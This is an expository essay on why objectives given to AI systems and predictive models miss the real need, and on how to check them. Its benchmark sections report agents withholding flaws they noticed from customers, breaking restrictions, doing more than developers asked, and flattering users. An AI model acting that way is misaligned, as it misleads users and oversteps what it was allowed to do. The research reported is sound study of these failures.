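Lawyers and economists have studied incomplete instructions for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

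A complete contract would set out what each side owes in every possible situation. People can't foresee every situation, and describing the ones they can foresee may cost more than it is worth. Courts also can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate. Designers of AI systems leave things out of objectives for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in objectives "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

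Incomplete contracts usually work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because someone who breaks one may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

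A rule against breaking vases would not solve this. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase hardly matters, unless those people believe breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what a community's rules imply in a new case, which they think is more feasible than programming in the rules.

They also draw on economics for what to do while the gaps remain. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a designer may do well to reward a measurable result less strongly when other important results are hard to measure.

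*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, and also describes a complete specification as infeasible. But language models have a large advantage over the robot with the boxes, because they have learned from enormous amounts of writing about law, manners and everyday life. Any current model could explain why people don't want their vases broken. It is less clear how reliably these models act on such knowledge when their instructions don't mention the vase.

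### A robot meets lava

Inverse reward design is a way to calculate how far to trust a stated objective. In an example adapted from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with invented numbers, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass. The designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that subtracts 1 point per square of dirt and 3 per square of grass. On the test map, the robot can cross six squares of dirt (−6) or take a shortcut over four squares of grass (−12). It takes the dirt path, as the designer hoped.

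Later the robot reaches a place with lava. The reward has no entry for lava, so the software counts it as 0. The robot can cross four squares of dirt and two of lava, or take a detour over ten squares of dirt. The lava route scores −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that follows the reward as written drives into the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. In symbols,

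P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of what the robot does *in the original setting* when it follows the stated reward. A higher β means a designer who is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The stated reward is good evidence of the true penalty for grass. Suppose β is 1 and the robot initially assigns equal probability to a true penalty of 3 points or 1 point per square of grass. Suppose also that the designer could choose between only two rewards, each leading to a different route on the test map.

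- If grass costs 3, the dirt path is worth −6 and the short cut −12. The designer would choose the reward that leads to the dirt path 99.8% of the time.
- If grass costs 1, the short cut is worth −4. The designer would choose the reward that leads to the dirt path only 12% of the time.

The designer chose that reward, so the probability that the penalty for grass is 3 rises from 50% to 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.119), or about 89%.

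The same reward gives the robot no evidence about the value of lava. No route on the test map crosses lava, so V is the same whatever lava is worth. If the robot starts with equal probabilities that a square of lava is worth +10, 0 or −10, those probabilities stay equal after it sees the reward.

| True value of a lava square | Route over lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 16 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
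| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

Even an uncertain robot would take the lava route if it chose by average outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. In their simulations, this cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than a literal one, even when its designer had given it no way to recognise lava. It did worse when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

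A robot this cautious would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot's uncertainty will be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

This reasoning would have protected the hospital from its ban on transfers. The five changes the hospital had tried rank in the same order whether the aim is to avoid transfers or to prevent deaths, so a system couldn't tell from them which aim the board had. The ban scores very differently under the two aims, so a cautious system would reject it. But the method would not have corrected the software that ranked patients by their medical costs. It assumes that the stated objective works well in the original setting, and ranking by cost picked the wrong people even among the patients the software was meant for.

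### Learning from what a person does

People also reveal what they want by what they do. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Russell, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities after each of the person's actions. Because they share the reward, both gain when the person teaches the machine about the goal. The machine also has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is evidence about the goal.

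For example, suppose a kitchen robot has to infer whether its owner wants to make bread or pancakes. Both need flour, but only bread needs yeast, so an owner who wants bread can make this clear at once by fetching the yeast first. If the robot is designed to assume that its owner will do this, it should interpret the owner fetching flour first as a sign that they want pancakes. That inference is sound if the owner is thinking about what the robot will infer, but unreliable if they fetched the flour first only because it was closer.

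*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the usual assumptions that the person knows the objective, and that the person and the robot both know the robot's starting probabilities. The person's best action then depends on what the robot currently believes. But people often don't know what they want until they see some options, as with the managers who were trying to define a good sales lead. The machine also needs an accurate model of how people's actions relate to their goals. Someone who replies to an infuriating post may not want to see more like it, and a machine that assumes otherwise will become more confident in its mistake with every reply.

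Most real systems also serve more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that acts for several people with different goals. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply here, so people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. In the hospital, each ward might exaggerate how much it needs the rapid-response team. People have less reason to misrepresent their preferences when doing so would leave them worse off, for example when they must show those preferences through choices they will have to live with.

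Early studies of assistants that infer a person's goal used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant for building tasks in Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for people and assistants who interact repeatedly, with a guarantee on the pair's performance. But these include an algorithm for the person, which real users are unlikely to follow.

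### Asking about the wrong thing

Developers train general-purpose assistants partly on people's preferences, and users then tell the assistants what to do in a prompt. A prompt states only part of what the user wants and may describe the wrong problem. Programmers call it an "XY problem" when someone asks about an attempted solution, X, but needs help with something else, Y. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, give the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo because the engine is making a terrifying rattle. Kimball's engineer did much the same by asking how to find the mean of 19 particle sizes.

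Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how easily a user's bad idea misleads AI agents. They took six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, such as "I think you need to update" a settings file. The original instructions stayed in place, so an agent could still succeed by ignoring the suggestion. The table shows average scores on two of the benchmarks.

| Model | Command-line tasks | With a bad suggestion | Customer service | With a bad suggestion |
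|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 85.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 91.4% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% | 89.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% | 89.1% | 68.8% |

The agents often noticed the problem but didn't mention it. In about 92% of the customer-service runs, they identified the flaw in the customer's idea, or the company rule against it, in their written reasoning. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the customer.

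A general warning about XY problems removed the loss on command-line tasks for Gemini 3.7 Flash and cut it from 47% to 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it made little difference when the two models were fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Even when ordered to follow the bad suggestions on that benchmark, agents still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks because they could run tests and correct themselves.

Every suggestion in this experiment was wrong, so an agent that ignored all of them would get a perfect score. Real users are often right about what is causing their problem, and the results don't show how often a more sceptical agent would reject good advice. The experiment was also easier than real life because the true goal was always in the prompt, whereas the driver never mentions the engine. The comparison between models is rough because, on the command-line tasks, the Gemini models were given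 suggestions they had written themselves, while Claude and GPT were given suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. All five models are also less capable than the best current models.

The problem also occurs outside artificial tests. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that programmers who describe a bug often add their own theory of its cause, and that agents frequently follow the theory when it is wrong.

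### Do agents ask?

An assistant that lacks an important detail should often ask for it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do, deleted key information and let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed every original version in at least one of three attempts. Its success rate fell to 47% with information missing, and rose to 78% when it could ask questions.

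Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A model's rate of asking also varied across tasks and studies. On simulated office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested the same three models on tasks from the same benchmark and got 52%, 23% and 0%. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came about halfway through the work on average, by which time an agent may have based much of its work on a wrong guess.

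Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks. They ran each model in four "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. They compared complete requests with ones that lacked the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions on the agent's actions. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the complete request.

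| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal usually stopped the agents from finishing, and answers would have helped a lot. A missing restriction didn't stop them, so they seldom asked about it and nearly always broke it. This resembles the vase example but is a harsher test, because a worker can guess that people value their vases, whereas some of these restrictions, such as a ban on opening a certain profile, may have been impossible to guess. Huang and colleagues had no human comparison group, and a new employee might have broken many of the same rules.

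Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues noticed that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to guess confidently and wrongly, while a complete omission could prompt them to ask a question. The estimates from Huang and colleagues fit this. Without answers, agents did better with a vague goal than with none (25.0% against 12.5%), but with answers they would have done worse with the vague goal (31.6% against 36.6%).

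How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Developers may therefore be able to get existing models to ask more questions by changing the harness.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions from real work rather than tests. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes where a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misread the developer's intention in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the developer had left an important gap in the request. One agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a restriction that the developer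 had stated, so clearer requests would not prevent every failure.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust, and the number of episodes per message fell over time. But the study could include only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so it left out any case where an agent solved the wrong problem and the developer was pleased with the result. Kimball found the same difficulty with statisticians in 1957.

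### Are broader systems safer?

Solving the wrong problem is only partly a fault of narrow systems that general-purpose ones will outgrow. The hospital's model turns a patient's records into a number and cannot take account of a nurse's objection. A general-purpose assistant can read the objection, look up how the rapid-response team works and ask what the list is for. The chatbots that interviewed patients diagnosed them more accurately than the one that let the patient lead. In Zhang and Coston's test, the newer language models nearly always allowed for past decisions once someone explained how help changes outcomes.

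Agents also seem to understand written requests fairly well. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), 5.5% of coding agents' claims about the stated task were wrong, compared with about 14% of their claims about the code and what their changes would do. But the stated task can still be the wrong one. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that an unchecked assumption about the task or the agent's surroundings was the most common trigger of the decisive error (30.7%).

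A more basic objection is that an assistant's estimate of what people want is itself a proxy. Much of it comes from ratings and comparisons, which developers can optimise for too strongly, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Such training can weaken the habit of questioning that is supposed to make broad systems safer, because a person with a bad plan may prefer an answer that goes along with it.

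Questions also take up people's time. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a developer wants numbered pages. A wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, and answering a question would take the developer 5 minutes. Asking saves 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, slightly more than the 5 minutes it takes, so it is worthwhile. If the agent is 90% sure, asking saves only 3 minutes, so the agent should carry on without asking. If a wrong guess would destroy 50 hours of work, the agent should ask even when it is 99% sure, because asking saves 30 minutes on average.

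Agents can, to some extent, adjust how often they ask questions to how busy the user is. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and still got about two thirds of the benefit. But weighing whether to ask works only if the agent's confidence is justified, because an agent that is 99% sure and wrong will seldom ask.

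Questioning a request can be presumptuous too. Someone who asks how to close a bank account doesn't have to give the assistant a reason. In about 10% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent did more than the developer asked, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. An agent that questions the task can also replace the user's judgement with its own. The analysts in the farming study usually followed their agent, and few of them mentioned it.

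A broader system also has more ways to do harm. A risk score can put the wrong patients on a list, but an agent with authority over the ward's rules could also forbid transfers to intensive care. Tang and colleagues compared agents inside code editors with agents that run from the command line, which usually have more freedom to act. When command-line agents did damage, it affected outside systems in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors. The two groups did different kinds of work, so freedom to act may explain only part of the difference.

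This evidence suggests that a broad system is most likely to notice that it has been given the wrong task when someone in the conversation knows the need and the system has a reason to ask. A capable assistant might well ask the hospital's data team which patients a visit would help, but nobody has measured that, so the hospital would still need an experiment to find out.

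## Checking whether the task serves the need

An experiment on patients is the slowest and most expensive check the hospital can make. The hospital can find many faults sooner and for less money, some of them before anyone trains a model.

### The decision and the oracle

The hospital can do the first check on paper, by writing down which decision the system will change, how staff make that decision now, and what result it expects. "Use AI to find patients who are getting worse" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be "Each night the rapid-response team will visit the ten patients on the list instead of the ten whom nurses phone about, and ward deaths will fall from 20 a month to 16." That is about 300 visits a month, so one visit in 75 would have to save a life, and the team can judge whether that is plausible. Writing this down also commits the board to a definition of failure,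 which is harder to agree on after a year's work.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose a longer set of questions about a system's validity. They avoid a yes-or-no checklist because a team that asks whether it has done everything needed before release has already assumed it will release something.

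After describing the decision, the team writes down the question it would ask an oracle that knew the future. The hospital might ask, "Who will die on this ward in the next week unless the team visits tonight?" The team then compares the oracle's answer with the outcomes in its database and asks which patients the two are likely to differ on. For example, if the database records transfers to intensive care, it could miss frail patients who die without being transferred because their doctors decided against intensive care. The database also doesn't record whether a visit would have prevented a death, which the hospital's question depends on.

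The team next checks the inputs and the population. Each input should have a plausible connection to the outcome, though not necessarily a direct causal one. Falling blood pressure clearly has such a connection to death. A bed number might predict deaths only because nurses put the sickest patients near their desk, and it would stop predicting them if the ward changed its layout. The past cases should also resemble the future ones. In a hypothetical child-welfare example from Coston and colleagues, the records run from 2015 to 2020, but in 2019 the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. Calls rose, and probably included some that nobody would have made before. Finally, the team states what the algorithm would add to the information staff already have.

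These questions can catch a bad label before anyone spends money on it, but only if someone taking part knows enough to answer them. That is a reason to include nurses or call screeners, as Coston and colleagues suggest. Their protocol is a sketch that they had not yet tested with practitioners, and they stress that passing it would not be enough to justify a system. The protocol also can't measure how much harm a fault would do.

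### A better model or more places

Even a valid prediction may be a poor use of money. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares improving a model with keeping the model and helping more people.

Suppose a school district has 10,000 pupils and can tutor 500 of them. Tutoring raises a pupil's exam score by 5 points on average, but the benefit varies from pupil to pupil with a standard deviation of 5. The district has a model that predicts each pupil's benefit and explains 9% of this variation. In Perdomo's simplest setting, where benefits follow a normal distribution, the gain per pupil in the district is

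V = αμ + γσ × φ(z).

α is the share of pupils who get tutoring (0.05), μ is the average benefit (5), σ is its standard deviation (5), and γ is the square root of the share of variation explained (√0.09 = 0.3). A share α of a standard normal distribution lies above the cut-off z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z, about 0.103 when α is 0.05. The first term is what the district would gain by choosing pupils at random, and the second is what the model adds.

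| Option | Total gain in exam points |
|---|---|
| 500 places, drawn at random | 2,500 |
| 500 places, current model (explains 9%) | 4,050 |
| 500 places, better model (explains 16%) | 4,560 |
| 600 places, current model | 4,790 |

Adding 100 places would do more good than the better model, which is worth about 70 places. If a place costs $1,000, the district should pay up to about $70,000 for the better model and spend any money beyond that on tutors.

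A better model improves only the choice of who gets the existing places, so it helps little when places are few. If the district could tutor 4,000 pupils, the same improvement would help as much as adding about 360 places. Perdomo defines the "prediction-access ratio" as the gain from expanding access divided by the gain from better prediction, and shows that when places are very scarce it grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the share of people who can get a place.

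The district's current model is still useful. It adds about 1,550 points to what a lottery would achieve, the same gain as 310 extra places filled at random. Perdomo also sets out limits to the analysis. It applies only to help that benefits most people, so it would not suit the phone company's calls, which drove customers away. It requires a planner who knows the costs, and it assumes that the model predicts the benefit itself. If the district's model instead predicted which pupils will fail, making it more accurate might add much less.

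German unemployment records allow a more realistic test. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used data on 274,515 jobseekers to predict how long each would be out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. To reach three quarters of these long-term cases, an employment office would have to screen roughly 40% of jobseekers, because screening only the 15% with the longest predicted spells would miss too many.

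For a model of this quality, adding screening capacity usually identified more of the people who would become long-term unemployed than an equal-sized increase in the variation the model explained. Better prediction mattered most when the model was nearly useless or nearly perfect. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper identified only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model, and a caseworker could explain it. However, the study measured how many people were identified, and identifying someone who will be unemployed for a year does not show that the office can help them.

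Whether it is better to choose individuals or whole groups for help varies between programmes. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) found that information about schools gave much of the value of individual scores in Wisconsin, but that choosing individuals did substantially better than choosing neighbourhoods in outreach to prevent evictions. In a simple mathematical model of aid described in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), choosing individuals works better only when the budget is high and the units, such as neighbourhoods, are not very unequal. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues therefore offer software that lets planners estimate the value of each option from their own data. That seems better than any general rule, though the software can only compare options that somebody has data on.

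### The case for not building

Some critics think that developers should usually not build the system at all. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about them. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare. They looked for seven flaws in each. Several also appeared in the hospital example, such as predicting an outcome when the need is to choose an action, using a poor label, and training on people unlike those the system will judge. Others concern how a system treats people, such as giving them no practical way to challenge a decision.

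Gaming is another of the seven. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have scored patients by how long they were likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every case. They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws, instead of leaving the public to prove harm afterwards. The presumption is weaker when little is at stake or people can go elsewhere, so a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday has less to justify than a court that predicts who will reoffend.

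Wang and colleagues discuss the case for using predictive models, much of which predates their paper. Officials who don't use a model must use rules or judgement. Johnson and Zhang, who defend prediction in government programmes, point out that rules are often crude, that nobody tests whether they achieve their aims, and that organised groups can lobby for their own category to be favoured. Human judgement is inconsistent and can be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy decisions need only a good forecast, as does deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Wang and colleagues answer that simple formulas can often match machine learning, that governments could test their rules, and that their own analysis found no real problem as simple as the umbrella decision.

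Wang and colleagues argue more convincingly about the burden of proof than about whether developers can fix the flaws. Their table of cases records that a flaw is present, often on partial evidence, but not how large it is or whether the rule or official that the system replaced did better. Two of their examples also proved partly fixable. Using a different label removed most of the racial gap in the health-cost study. They cite Epic's first sepsis model as evidence of the limits of prediction, but the second is much more accurate. The German figures suggest that social outcomes may be harder to predict than sepsis. All four critics later joined Liu and colleagues in a paper on how to design and judge such systems by the effects of the decisions they lead to, which is closer to reforming the systems than rejecting them.

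Their alternatives are useful even to a team that decides to build a model. One is to sort people into broad categories that the public can understand and debate, as the United States did when it gave COVID-19 vaccines first to health workers and then largely by age. Another is a partial lottery, which sets a minimum standard and draws at random among everyone who meets it. This avoids ranking similar candidates whom a model can barely tell apart. Because the draw is random, it also produces the data an evaluator needs.

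### Comparing rival labels

Once development starts, the hospital can train one model on transfers, one on deaths and one on emergency calls for cardiac arrest, then compare their lists of ten patients. If the lists nearly match, the choice of label matters little. Where the lists differ, experienced nurses can read the patients' notes without knowing which model chose whom, and say whom they would have visited. The health-cost study used a similar comparison to expose a faulty label. This comparison will miss a fault that all the labels share, such as failing to record patients whom nobody examined.

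The travel website Booking.com repeatedly has to choose how to define what its models predict. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) describes its attempt to predict which customers have flexible travel dates. A flexible customer might be one who looks at many dates, books different dates from those first searched, or would move a trip only for a much better price. Each definition gives a different label and a different model.

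The company compares candidate labels by how many customers they would affect, how easy they are to learn, how closely they match the idea they are meant to capture, and how much bias they introduce. For example, a label based on booked dates excludes everyone who didn't book. To test for this bias, the team trains a second model to distinguish customers who have a label from those who don't. If a simple model can do this easily, the two groups are very different, and a model trained on one may work badly on the other.

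Preferring labels that are easy to learn carries some risk. In the target-choice experiment, students drifted towards less relevant targets when they saw only performance. When several labels look reasonable, Booking.com builds a model for each and tests them all on randomly chosen live customers, a safeguard that most hospitals lack.

### When a better score changes nothing

Those live tests also show whether an improvement on stored data carries over to real use. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reviews about 150 models that Booking.com had built. For 23 pairs of older and newer models, it compares the change in offline score with the change in a business measure in a randomised trial. The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27, so the improvement in a model's offline score was almost no help in predicting the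 improvement in the business measure.

But 23 comparisons can't rule out a modest positive relationship, which random variation in the live results would partly hide. The models were also already successful, and the first version of a model may have captured most of the available value. The result gives more reason to distrust further improvements in a score than to think that accuracy never matters.

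Mavridis and colleagues explain several reasons why a more accurate model may bring little benefit. One is that two good models mostly agree. Suppose the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one reaches 90% by correcting half of the old one's mistakes without adding any. The two then differ for only 10% of customers, and the rest see no change. Another reason is that a page may need only a rough prediction. If the website uses a model to decide whether to remind parents to enter their children's ages, a slightly better guess about who is a parent may hardly matter.

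The later review adds an example of Goodhart's law. A model optimised for clicks may recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer is viewing. Customers click to compare them, but the extra options can make it harder to choose and book.

A live test can mislead too. A more complex model may slow the page down, and customers who tire of waiting can make a good recommendation look useless. Booking.com separates the two effects by dividing customers into three groups. The first gets the old page. For the second, Booking.com runs the new model but doesn't use its output, and for the third it runs the model and uses the output. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the delay, and comparing the last two shows the value of the prediction. A hospital could similarly compute scores for every ward and show them on only half, chosen at random.

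### Surrogates for results that take years

The people who run a booking website learn within days whether somebody booked. Schools, cancer clinics and newspapers may wait years for the result they want, so they often judge a change by a surrogate outcome, an earlier measure used in place of that result.

The best-known warning comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), one of the later trials that overturned the case for drugs against irregular heartbeats. Researchers gave a drug to heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats, kept those whose extra beats it suppressed, and randomly assigned them to continue on the drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on a drug, 63 had died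 (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The surrogate, extra heartbeats, had improved in all these patients before the comparison began, but the drugs still more than doubled the death rate.

In 1989, shortly before these results, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. As Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, summarise it, the treatment and the final outcome must be independent once the surrogate is known. In symbols, with A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome,

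P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

For the heart drugs, this means that patients with equally frequent extra beats should be equally likely to die whether or not they take the drug. The simplest case is a drug that affects survival only by changing the heartbeats. In CAST, the drugs evidently did harm in some other way.

The condition is hard to check in data. A patient on placebo with few extra beats probably has a fairly healthy heart, while a patient on the drug with equally few may have a badly damaged heart whose extra beats the drug has suppressed. The second patient is more likely to die even if the drug does no harm. A difference in death rates at the same level of S therefore doesn't prove that the drug affects the risk of death by another path. Statisticians have also found cases where a surrogate meets a formal definition of validity and still moves in the opposite direction from the outcome.

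One response is to combine many surrogates, because a treatment may work by several paths and a single measure is likely to miss some. Yang and colleagues tried this at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. The newspaper aimed to raise revenue over three years but couldn't wait that long before every campaign.

In August 2018 the *Globe* cut the price for 806 subscribers from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks. Chance decided who got the discount, with better odds for people who seemed likely to cancel, and about 45,000 subscribers were in the analysis. The researchers then took these steps:

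- From older records, they trained a model to predict a subscriber's long-term revenue from the first six months of payments and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website.
- Six months into the experiment, they used that model to estimate each participant's long-term revenue. This estimate is the "surrogate index", E[Y | S, X], where X is what the newspaper knew about the subscriber beforehand.
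- They treated the estimates as if they were the real outcomes, and learned which kinds of subscriber would bring in more money with a discount.

The method assumes that the discount affects long-term revenue only through the six months of reading and payments, and that the old relationship between these and revenue still holds. The second assumption could fail if, say, only devoted readers used to follow local sport and the discount drew in casual ones. But to decide who should get the discount, the newspaper only needs the estimated effect to have the right sign. If a discount would earn $30 from a subscriber and the index estimates $10, the newspaper still makes the right offer.

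After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could compare the index with actual revenue over that period. The rule learned from six months of surrogates earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than a rule learned from the true 18-month figures, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules gave the same result for 72% of subscribers. The experiment showed no clear difference in revenue between them, though a real loss of $8 each would come to about $360,000 across 45,000 subscribers. Waiting for the true figures would also have delayed the newspaper's better-chosen offers by a year.

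Rules based on short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat giving no discounts. This makes sense because the discount reduces each subscriber's payments by up to $15.52 in the first eight weeks, and its benefit comes later. An index using only the first month's data failed too, since no subscriber had yet faced the return to full price.

The *Globe* tried six offers in a second experiment in 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers. Under the best rule, about a quarter of subscribers received only a thank-you email. Yang and colleagues put the total gain from the two rules at $4 million to $5 million over three years, but this is a projection from the index. The comparison with real revenue covered only 18 months, one newspaper and one kind of discount. A school or hospital that wanted to copy the method would need old records that include the long-term result, and ideally would repeat the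 comparison when the real results arrived.

### Trials that measure the need

A randomised trial of the finished system can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring directly whether the system meets the need. The hospital gives the list to randomly chosen wards and compares deaths there with deaths in the other wards. The result reflects everything that affects whether the score helps patients, including unread alerts and bed shortages. The trial would also detect harm through a mechanism nobody had anticipated, as CAST did.

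Such trials are expensive because the outcomes people care about most are often rare. Suppose 2% of patients die on the wards and the hospital hopes to reduce this to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 73,000 patients in each group, even if it could assign patients individually. At 20,000 admissions a year, this would take more than seven years, and assigning whole wards would take longer. By then the hospital would probably have replaced the model. A trial of how quickly patients get antibiotics might need only a few hundred people, which helps explain why researchers so often choose such outcomes.

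*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published up to November 2023. In 81% of them the AI system succeeded on the trial's main measure, but those measures mostly concerned diagnosis, such as how many abnormalities doctors found. More than 40% of the trials were in gastroenterology, where many systems point out polyps (small growths) during an examination of the bowel. Removing some polyps prevents cancer, but others would never have become dangerous, so the number found is another surrogate. Nearly two thirds of the trials took place at a single centre, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. The 81% is therefore good evidence that AI can help doctors detect things, but much weaker evidence that it helps patients live longer or feel better. Larger trials have since measured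 outcomes closer to what patients need. For example, the Swedish mammography trial has reported how many cancers were found between screenings, though it has not yet reported deaths.

The hospital could more easily test the narrower question of whether visits prevent deaths among patients ranked near the cutoff. Its team can visit only ten patients a night, and the model probably can't tell the sixth patient on the list from the fifteenth with any confidence. The team could visit the top five and choose the other five at random from the ten patients ranked sixth to fifteenth. Nurses could still call the team to anyone who worried them. In a year, about 1,825 patients would be chosen at random for a visit and as many left out, assuming that nobody appears twice. If 10% of such patients die without a visit and 8% with one, the hospital would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have a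 good chance of detecting the difference, which would take 21 months.

The lottery would show whether visits save patients near the cut-off, but not whether the list as a whole is better than the nurses' phone calls. To learn that, the hospital would have to compare wards that use the list with wards that rely on calls. But the lottery takes no visits away from the wards, and it can continue when the data team installs a new model or the patients change. *The Boston Globe* kept some randomness in its second round of offers for the same reason.
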